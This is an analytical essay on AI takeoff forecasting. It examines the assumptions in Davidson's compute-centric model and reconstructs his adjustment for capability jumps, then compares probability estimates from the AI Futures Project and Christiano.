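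Part of this disagreement comes from where the measurement starts. The reviewer measures from the easiest useful task to the hardest, but Davidson starts when AI can already do 20% of tasks. In Davidson's best-guess run, the full distance from the first automated task to AGI is six orders of magnitude, and the gap covers four of them, so the reviewer's eight is closer to his estimate than it looks. The reviewer also finds one of Davidson's estimates too high, because people with larger brains don't learn from more data. Accounting for this leaves about half the gap that Davidson first calculated by comparing human brain sizes.

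A wider gap brings AGI forward if the AGI requirement is held fixed, so it would delay AGI only if the last tasks are harder than Davidson thought.

### The decades AI took to master chess and Go

AI Impacts found that AI took decades to go from beginner level to beating the best players at chess, Go and draughts. Davidson treats this as an important argument for slow takeoff. If AI took decades to cross the human range in a single game, a forecast that it will do so for most valuable work within ten years needs some explanation.

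He suggests four explanations. The first is that the gap is at the upper end of his estimates, and AGI needs a great deal of compute. The second is that the older programs relied on rules written by people, received less investment, and got no help from AI in their own development. The third is that the relevant range is narrower than the one AI Impacts measured, which includes beginners, who aren't paid to play chess. The fourth is that the gap across the economy may be narrower than in those games, perhaps because it is hard to automate only part of a job.

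The *Takeoff speeds report* gives figures for the third explanation. In Go, the best player is about 2,800 Elo points above an intermediate amateur. Each doubling of training compute improved DeepMind's program by about 300 to 700 points:

2,800 ÷ 700 = 4 doublings, and 2,800 ÷ 300 ≈ 9 doublings

That distance is one to three orders of magnitude. Starting slightly below professional level instead reduces it to about 1,400 points, or 0.5 to 1.5 orders of magnitude, which would take one to three years at half an order of magnitude a year.

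Recent results in software work also suggest years rather than decades. If METR's time horizon doubles every 129 days, AI will take a little under two years to progress from tasks that take a person an hour to tasks that take a 40-hour working week. But a day-long task may need no more skill than an hour-long one, and METR's tasks come mostly from a few fields. The history of board games is therefore weak evidence against a fast takeoff in programming, but it remains relevant to work where computers can't easily check the results.

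### Delays in using AI and in moving workers

In Davidson's model, AI starts helping as soon as it can do a task and there are enough chips to run it. In reality, organisations have to test it and change how they work. This delays AI's help with research, which lengthens takeoff and makes AGI arrive later.

Delays can also have the opposite effect if they get shorter as AI improves. Suppose AGI arrives five years after AI that can do 20% of tasks, and firms take three years to adopt the weaker system but one year to adopt AGI. Firms then adopt the two systems only three years apart, even though the capabilities arrived five years apart. The one-year limit in Davidson's definition of "readily" already captures some of this effect by narrowing the gap.

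*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* doubts that a narrower gap is a good substitute for real delays. Both can shorten takeoff, but they lead to different paths. Software progress can run away only if the delay between improving an AI and using it keeps falling towards zero. If some delay always remains, progress can't run away in that sense, however narrow the gap is. The reviewer wanted Davidson either to justify assuming that the delay disappears or to model it.

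Delays in using AI for research can add at most seven years to takeoff in the best-guess run, because takeoff takes seven years longer with no help from AI than with immediate help. Delays of only a few months would add much less. Davidson expects delays to be short in AI research and chip production because there are no customers to persuade and fewer rules.

Recent evidence supports his view for at least one AI company, since AI's share of Anthropic's research and development couldn't have risen so fast in 2026 if each new system took years to adopt. Other industries may still be much slower. *Monte Carlo analysis*, which tabulates results from the main simulations, gives a median of 2.4 years for world economic growth to rise from 5% to 20% a year. That figure is probably too low, because the model ignores delays outside research as well.

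The model also assumes that workers move immediately from automated tasks to the remaining ones. This is reasonable when AI takes over part of a job and the same person does the rest, but less so when a whole occupation disappears. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson gives the example of lorry drivers, who couldn't immediately take up other work. He doesn't expect AI to eliminate whole jobs within AI research, so he thinks the effect on takeoff would be small.

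### Data and training environments

Better AI needs material to learn from as well as computing power. For language models, that has mostly meant text written by people. For AI that learns by trial and error, it means environments, such as sets of programming problems with automatic tests. Davidson's model includes neither, so in the model, more compute and better algorithms are always enough to improve AI.

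Leaving out data could bias the estimate either way. If good data is hard to collect, a shortage may hold AI back even when developers have enough chips. If AI can produce its own training material, the supply of data may grow quickly and shorten takeoff. Davidson suggests that a fuller model would have a combined gap, which developers could cross with more compute, better data or both. He notes that the supply of high-quality data, unlike the other inputs, wasn't already doubling every one to three years.

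There were also practical reasons to expect a data shortage. Publishers were withdrawing their text from training sets, authors were suing AI companies, and training repeatedly on AI-written text can make models worse. Yet AI progress sped up after 2024 in fields where computers can check the answers, which lets developers create large numbers of new exercises. Data hasn't been a tight limit in those fields so far.

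The evidence is weaker for work that only people can judge, such as negotiation or management. If progress stays fast in checkable work and slow elsewhere, AI will be able to do 20% of tasks sooner but take longer to get from there to 100%. A shortage of data would then lengthen takeoff, partly because takeoff would start sooner. When AGI arrived would depend on how long it took to collect the hardest data, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

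### Investment and the supply of chips

The model doesn't calculate whether investing in AI is profitable for a company, but assumes that spending speeds up once AI can automate 6% of tasks. Davidson calls this a significant weakness. He told Hilton that AI companies might not earn enough from what they create, and might be unable to raise the money for training runs costing much more than about $5 billion. That would delay AGI and probably lengthen takeoff.

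Investment has risen sooner than the model in *Monte Carlo analysis* projected. The faster growth in spending begins around 2036 or 2037 in the median run, and before mid-2026 in only about a tenth of runs, but the investment boom was well under way by 2025. So a lack of money has not held AI back in the way Hilton asked about, though investors could still withdraw if revenue disappoints.

Early spending brings AGI closer but doesn't always shorten takeoff, because it leaves fewer spare chips for later. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that a single training run could use at most about 10% of the world's computing power over a year, which in 2022 would have been between 2 × 10²⁷ and 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

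Davidson guesses that the largest training run's share of the world's chips could grow toward that limit about tenfold every two years after investment speeds up. He can also imagine a hundredfold rise in one year, for example if one company bought most of a leading chipmaker's output, or a tenfold rise that takes four years. If the gap is two orders of magnitude and the share still has room to grow a hundredfold, the one-year rise would complete takeoff without any other progress.

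Slow growth in chip production is a less serious worry for the length of takeoff. Davidson expects the number of chips to grow by about 22% a year, based on past growth at the chipmaker TSMC, wartime munitions production and the time it takes to build factories. He would be surprised by a rate below 10% or above 40%. In the toy calculation, the last three orders of magnitude would take 8.6 years at 10% growth and 6.3 years at 40%, instead of 7.5. A war over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips, could have a much larger effect. It would delay AGI if it came before takeoff, and would also lengthen takeoff if it came during it.

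### The link between easy and hard tasks

The way the model's code ties easy tasks to the AGI requirement and the gap affects dates much more than durations. For 5% of tasks, the rule is:

compute for 5% = AGI requirement ÷ gap^(9.5 ÷ 7)

Suppose a forecaster decides that the hardest tasks need a thousand times more compute than expected but that the first 20% are no harder than before. The AGI requirement rises from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ FLOP, and the gap widens from four orders of magnitude to seven. The compute needed for 5% of tasks then falls by a factor of about twelve, from about 4 × 10³⁰ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, and the faster growth in investment begins about 2.5 years earlier. There is no obvious reason why, in the real world, the easiest tasks should be easier because the hardest ones are harder.

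The problem also appears when the gap narrows. Suppose AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP and a new method then takes it almost directly to AGI. Davidson's rule delays the rise in investment by about three years, so AGI arrives only a little over a year earlier than in the best-guess run. If the requirements for easy tasks stay fixed instead, AGI arrives 3.4 years earlier. Takeoff lasts a little over nine months in either case.

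The second version seems more realistic, since companies in the current investment boom spent heavily on AI before they knew how hard the last tasks would be.

### Direction and size of each bias

The table gives the effect of correcting each assumption on its own. The sizes come from different calculations, and several corrections overlap, so adding the sizes would count some effects twice.

| Assumption | Effect on length of takeoff | Effect on arrival of AGI | Size |
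|---|---|---|---|
| AGI needs about 10³⁶ FLOP | Shorter if the requirement is lower | Earlier | With 10³¹, median takeoff falls from 2.9 to 1.7 years and the median date moves from 2043 to 2034 |
| Software doubles every 2.2 to 2.5 years | Shorter | Earlier | Last three OOMs take 4.2 years instead of 7.5 in the toy calculation; AGI two to five years earlier |
| Hardware and software gains don't compound | Shorter | Earlier | One change like the transformer cuts a gap of 4 OOMs to 3.4 |
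| Best guess leaves out longer thinking | Shorter, or unchanged | Earlier | AGI about five years earlier |
| Unautomated tasks are a strong bottleneck | Shorter if the bottleneck is weaker | Earlier | Largest gain at 50% automation rises from 8 to 32 times if *ρ* is −0.25 |
| AI's strengths vary widely between tasks | Shorter if they don't | Depends on the AGI requirement | Takeoff of 0.5 to 2 years in the one-scale model |
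| The gap is about four OOMs | Longer if the gap is wider | Earlier if the AGI requirement stays the same, later if it rises | 16 years for eight OOMs, at half an OOM a year |
| AI helps research without delay | Longer | Later | At most 5 to 12 years in the best-guess run; probably much less |
| Workers change tasks at once | Slightly longer | Slightly later | Probably small in AI research |
| Training a new system takes no time | Longer, mainly for the shortest takeoffs | Slightly later | Three months or more per generation |
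| Data is never scarce | Longer if hard tasks lack data, shorter if AI can supply its own | Later or earlier | Unknown |
| Investment waits until AI can do 6% of tasks | Mixed, since early spending uses up spare chips | Earlier | The boom began sooner than in about nine-tenths of runs |
| Harder final tasks make early tasks easier | Little change | Earlier or later | Moves the rise in investment by 2.5 to 3 years in two examples |

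## How the probability of a fast takeoff is adjusted

A forecaster whose model has no jumps can account for them by estimating the chance of a fast takeoff with a jump and without one, then averaging the two estimates, weighted by how likely each case is. Davidson instead adjusted his results by eye, and got a higher probability of a fast takeoff than this calculation gives using his own estimate of a 6% chance of a jump.

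### The rule for combining the two cases

chance of takeoff under one year = (1 − *p*) × *F* + *p* × *G*

Here *p* is the chance of a jump, *F* is the chance of a takeoff under one year without a jump, and *G* is the chance with one. Davidson's simulations put *F* at about 15%, and he puts *p* at 6%. If a jump always made takeoff last less than a year, *G* would be 100%:

0.94 × 15% + 0.06 × 100% ≈ 20%

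The total rises by about five percentage points rather than six because some takeoffs with a jump would have been fast anyway. In general:

increase = *p* × (*G* − *F*)

Jumps therefore make less difference to someone who already expects a fast takeoff. In the simulations where AGI takes only about 10³¹ FLOP to train, *F* is about 30%, and the same 6% chance of a jump adds four percentage points.

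The rule works for any length of takeoff. The table applies it to Davidson's main simulations, assuming that a jump always completes takeoff within 0.3 years.

| Length of takeoff | Chance of a shorter one, no jumps | Chance of a shorter one, 6% chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 years | 1% | 7% |
| 1 year | 15% | 20% |
| 2.9 years | 50% | 53% |
| 7.6 years | 80% | 81% |
| 12.5 years | 90% | 91% |

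A small chance of a jump barely changes the middle of the distribution, but it makes a takeoff of less than four months about seven times as likely.

### What Davidson did

In his reply to Hilton, Davidson said that he adds 5–10% to the probability of a very fast takeoff to allow for jumps that the simulations leave out. In the published report, he adds about 10% to the probability of a takeoff in under one year, mostly because of a possible jump. He must mean percentage points, since he starts from 15% and his final figure is about 25%. He also generally lengthens his takeoff estimates by about 30% to allow for practical delays.

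The table compares his final estimates with the simulations. All times are in years.

| Percentile | All cognitive tasks, simulations | All cognitive tasks, Davidson | AI research tasks, simulations | AI research tasks, Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
| 50% | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80% | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

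For all cognitive tasks, the median takeoff time rises by only about five weeks, but very short and very long takeoffs both become more likely. Delays lengthen takeoff and jumps shorten it, so the two corrections nearly cancel at the median. Davidson gives a 3% chance that takeoff will last less than 0.1 years, or about five weeks. He describes all these probabilities as "still massively in flux".

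### Reconstructing the adjustment

Davidson gives no formula for his final percentiles, so the calculation below is a reconstruction. It assumes that he first made every simulated takeoff 30% longer and then added jumps that always shorten takeoff to less than one year.

Lengthening moves the tenth percentile from 0.8 years to 1.04, which leaves just under 10% of takeoffs below one year. Interpolating between Davidson's final percentiles gives about 25%. With 9.5% for the lengthened simulations, the chance of a jump has to be:

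*p* = (25% − 9.5%) ÷ (100% − 9.5%) ≈ 17%

If he added percentage points to the probability of short takeoffs without scaling down the no-jump case, he would have needed about 15.5. Either way, the allowance for jumps is about 15–17%, well above his 6%.

Using 6% in this calculation gives a total of about 15%, the same as in the original simulations, because the jumps add about as much probability as the delays remove. The table shows the result of each step, based on interpolation between the published percentiles.

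| | Chance of under 1 year | Median | 80th percentile | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations | 15% | 2.9 years | 7.6 years | 12.5 years |
| 30% longer, no jumps | Just under 10% | 3.8 years | 9.9 years | 16 years |
| 30% longer, 6% chance of a jump | 15% | 3.5 years | 9.4 years | 16 years |
| 30% longer, 17% chance of a jump | 25% | 2.9 years | 8.4 years | 14 years |
| Davidson's final estimates | 25% | 3 years | 10 years | 20 years |

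A 17% chance of a jump reproduces Davidson's median almost exactly, but not his 90th percentile of 20 years. To get that figure, he would have had to lengthen the slowest takeoffs by about 80% instead of 30%.

Only 1% of the simulated takeoffs last less than 0.3 years, but Davidson's final probability of a takeoff that short is 10%. Lengthening the simulated takeoffs can only reduce the 1%, so at least nine percentage points must come from something outside the simulations.

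His estimates for AI research tasks imply a similar number. Only about 2% of the simulations go from 20% to 100% of those tasks in under a year, and less than 1% do after lengthening. Davidson gives 10%, so jumps would have to account for nine or ten percentage points. The allowance may be smaller on this measure because AI research is easier to automate than other work, so the measured period starts earlier. By the time AI can do 20% of all tasks, it may have been able to do 20% of research tasks for more than a year. A jump at that point could make takeoff fast across the economy but not in AI research.

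### Why the allowance is larger than 6%

Davidson may not have lengthened the fastest takeoffs. He gives about a 15% chance of a takeoff of under a year if there are no discontinuities, which matches the simulations before any lengthening. Raising 15% to 25% requires only a 12% chance of a jump. The 5–10 points in his reply to Hilton would require a 6–12% chance, so his 6% fits the bottom of that range but is too low to produce the ten points in the published report.

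Smaller jumps could explain some of the difference, because the 6% covers only jumps worth more than ten years of progress. In the simulations, the median gap is about 3.3 orders of magnitude and the median takeoff lasts 2.9 years, or about 1.1 orders of magnitude a year if progress is smooth. A jump of 2.2 orders of magnitude would shorten that takeoff to one year. That jump equals about five and a half years of progress at the rate Davidson assumed before takeoff, about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

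The historical record shows roughly how many more jumps a lower threshold would include. AI Impacts found 39 jumps of more than 100 years and 88 of more than ten, so lowering the threshold by a factor of ten multiplied the count by about 2.3. If this pattern held below ten years, lowering the threshold to five and a half years would raise Davidson's 6% to only 7% or 8%. But the researchers were looking for large jumps and probably missed many small ones, so the increase could be greater.

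Another possible reason for the adjustment is doubt about the model, since its limits on each input may make the results too narrow at both ends. Davidson doesn't give this reason, but it would help explain why his final distribution is wider in both directions.

He may also have added a round number without working out what chance of a jump it implied. With the lower compute requirement for AGI, his probability of a takeoff under one year is about 40%, compared with about 30% in the simulations. The difference is again ten points, but the same chance of a jump should add fewer points when takeoff is already likely to be fast. Assuming no lengthening of takeoff, the ten points imply a 12% chance of a jump in the main analysis and 14% with the lower requirement.

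Someone who accepts the 6% and applies it consistently would therefore put the chance of a takeoff under one year at 15–20%, rather than Davidson's 25%. Where the estimate falls in that range depends on how much they think delays affect the fastest takeoffs, and it would fall below that range if some jumps would leave takeoff longer than a year.

### Mistakes in adjusting for jumps

The simulations' 15% chance of a fast takeoff includes no allowance for jumps, so setting *p* to zero in the rule leaves *F* unchanged at 15%. A sceptic about jumps who subtracted six points to get 9% would be removing an allowance that was never added. Only Davidson's personal estimate of 25% includes one. Removing it gives 15%, or just under 10% if the sceptic also makes every takeoff 30% longer.

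It's also easy to count the same possibility twice, as a narrow gap and as a jump. Davidson's 6% starts from the frequency of historical jumps of every kind, so it may include some that his simulations already cover. Of the ten events behind the largest robust jumps, the transatlantic flight, the ballistic missile and perhaps nuclear weapons involved gradual progress past a threshold, as a fast takeoff across a narrow gap would. If three-tenths of the 6% overlaps with the simulations in this way, only 4.2% should go into the rule, and the total falls from 20% to between 18% and 19%.

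The largest overestimate comes from assuming that every jump covers the whole gap, when some would cover only its beginning or end.

Suppose a jump is worth four orders of magnitude, which is ten years of progress at 0.4 a year. The gap is again 3.3 orders of magnitude, and smooth progress covers 1.1 a year. Takeoff then lasts less than a year only if the jump covers more than 2.2 orders of magnitude of the gap. If the jump is equally likely to start at any point that makes it overlap the gap, it will cover that much about 40% of the time. Suppose the other jumps leave the chance of a fast takeoff at 15%:

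*G* = 40% + 60% × 15% ≈ 50%

chance of takeoff under one year = 0.94 × 15% + 0.06 × 50% ≈ 17%

With this value of *G*, a 6% chance of a jump adds only about two percentage points to the probability of a fast takeoff. Also correcting for the overlap with narrow gaps lowers the total to about 16%. Raising the probability from 15% to Davidson's 25% would require a 29% chance of a jump.

This example's value of *G* is probably too low to use with Davidson's 6%, because that figure is for a jump around the human range and so already excludes some jumps that barely touch the gap. The example also leaves out partial jumps that could make a nearly fast takeoff fast. But *G* is clearly below 100%, so the 20% in the first calculation is an upper limit for those values of *F* and *p*.

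### How the AI Futures Project adjusts its forecasts

The AI Futures Project also adjusts its simulation results for factors the simulations leave out. In December 2025 Eli Lifland raised the probability of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year from the model's 26% to 30%, and in under three years from 43% to 60%. He did this mainly because the model does not include the automation of chip research, chip production and the wider economy. Daniel Kokotajlo also moved probability from slow takeoffs to fast ones, and the AI Futures Project published the result as a distribution he had "just eyeballed".

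Brendan Halstead, another member of the project, used explicit rules in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) to adjust the estimated time from the Automated Coder to "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Halstead thought the model might miss steps in AI research that have to happen one after another, so he gave each simulated takeoff a 25% chance of having a minimum length of six months. This removes a quarter of the takeoffs shorter than six months, but doesn't change the share shorter than a year.

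He also limited how long takeoff could last, because the model leaves out automated chip research and production. For each simulation, he chose a maximum of two years, five years, ten years or no limit, with equal probability. This halves the chance of a takeoff longer than five years and cuts the chance of one longer than ten years by three-quarters.

Davidson made the opposite adjustments, raising the probability of both very short and very long takeoffs. One reason for the difference is that the models leave out different things. Davidson's simulations already include automated chip research, so he did not need Halstead's limits on long takeoffs. Halstead's rules are also easier to check, because anyone with the simulations can change the 25% or the six months and see what happens.

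In November 2026 the project adjusted its forecasts to fit new evidence. METR had estimated that progress at Anthropic had about doubled in speed, and it attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone was making progress about 1.7 times as fast (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They kept only the simulations that matched this figure. In the median remaining simulation, AI that can replace all of a company's human researchers arrives in February 2027.

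Unlike adding jumps, filtering simulations only makes some of the model's existing paths more likely, so it can't produce a jump if none of them has one. It is also less reliable when the model gave the evidence a very low probability. Even Kokotajlo's version, the project's most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. A few unusual simulations may match the new figure for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues also looked for faults in the model itself.

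Their forecast combines the filtered model with simpler extrapolations. They expect AI that can replace all human researchers to arrive in 2027, and give a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time* (2026), puts the chance that AI can replace all human researchers in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

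The main evidence is hard for outsiders to assess. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but the company redacted the most important data from their report, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

One of the simpler estimates in the update comes from a newer toy model by Davidson, which predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if software feedback keeps accelerating progress without more chips. To get an overall probability of superintelligence within a year, a forecaster would have to combine the cases where the feedback is and isn't strong enough, as before, with *p* as the probability that it is.

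### Christiano's probabilities in 2021 and 2026

In 2021 Christiano put about 30% on a fast takeoff, which he defined by how quickly world output doubles, and perhaps 10–20% on the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expected. He had chosen the four-year threshold in his definition so that a fast takeoff would be more abrupt than anything in history. A commenter replied that AI Impacts had found two apparent precedents, around the time people took up farming. Christiano accepted the correction, though he doubted the ancient data.

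Those figures are now mainly of historical interest. In his 2026 Hinton Lectures, Christiano argued that capabilities will probably improve much faster within a year or two, as AI automates AI research (Christiano, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). He now gives about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development continues at its present pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言* (2026), a repost of a Japanese news article.

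His 2026 estimate of one-third is close to his 2021 estimate of 30%, but this doesn't mean his view has stayed the same. The earlier estimate was about how abruptly the economy would accelerate, whenever that happened, while the later one is about whether a particular kind of AI will exist by a particular date.

### Why these probabilities can't be averaged

The forecasts are about different events, so some can come true while others don't in the same future. Suppose AI can do 20% of cognitive tasks in June 2026. The Automated Coder arrives in February 2027, AI matches top experts at all cognitive tasks in November, and superintelligence follows in January 2028. Regulation then delays its use. World output doubles between 2028 and 2032, and doubles again during 2033.

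| Forecast | Probability | Does it come true? |
|---|---|---|
| AI goes from 20% to 100% of tasks in under a year (Davidson) | About 25% | No, it takes 17 months |
| AI goes from the Automated Coder to superintelligence in under a year (Lifland, December 2025) | 30% | Yes, it takes 11 months |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues, November 2026) | 35–65% | Yes |
| Superintelligence arrives within a year of November 2026 (Christiano, 2026) | About 33% | No, it is two months late |
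| Output doubles in one year before it completes a four-year doubling (Christiano, 2021) | About 30% | No |

The average of these probabilities is about one-third if we count the 35–65% range as 50%. But this average isn't the probability of any event in the table, or of a "fast takeoff" under any single definition.

A forecast of when AGI will arrive doesn't determine how long takeoff will last unless we also know when takeoff starts. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance that AGI, meaning AI that can do all cognitive tasks, will arrive before 2028, and takeoff starts when AI can do 20% of those tasks. If AI reached 20% at the end of 2025, the chance of a takeoff under one year could be almost zero, because AGI might be very unlikely before 2027. But if AI reaches 20% only after the start of 2027, the chance must be at least 50%, because any arrival before 2028 would mean that takeoff lasted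 less than a year.

The forecasts are also based on different assumptions about policy. The AI Futures Project's estimate of 35–65% is conditional on there being no substantial deliberate slowdown. Suppose someone takes 50% from that range, but thinks there is a 20% chance of a slowdown that would prevent Top-Expert-Dominating AI from arriving before 2028. Their overall probability should be 0.8 × 50%, or 40%.

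Forecasts of different intervals constrain each other when one interval contains the other. Going from 20% of tasks to superintelligence can't take less time than going from 20% to 100%, if superintelligence comes after AI can do every task. Someone who accepts Davidson's 25% probability that the shorter interval takes under a year therefore can't give the longer one more than a 25% probability of doing so. This limit doesn't apply to the time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence, because that interval probably starts and ends later than Davidson's.
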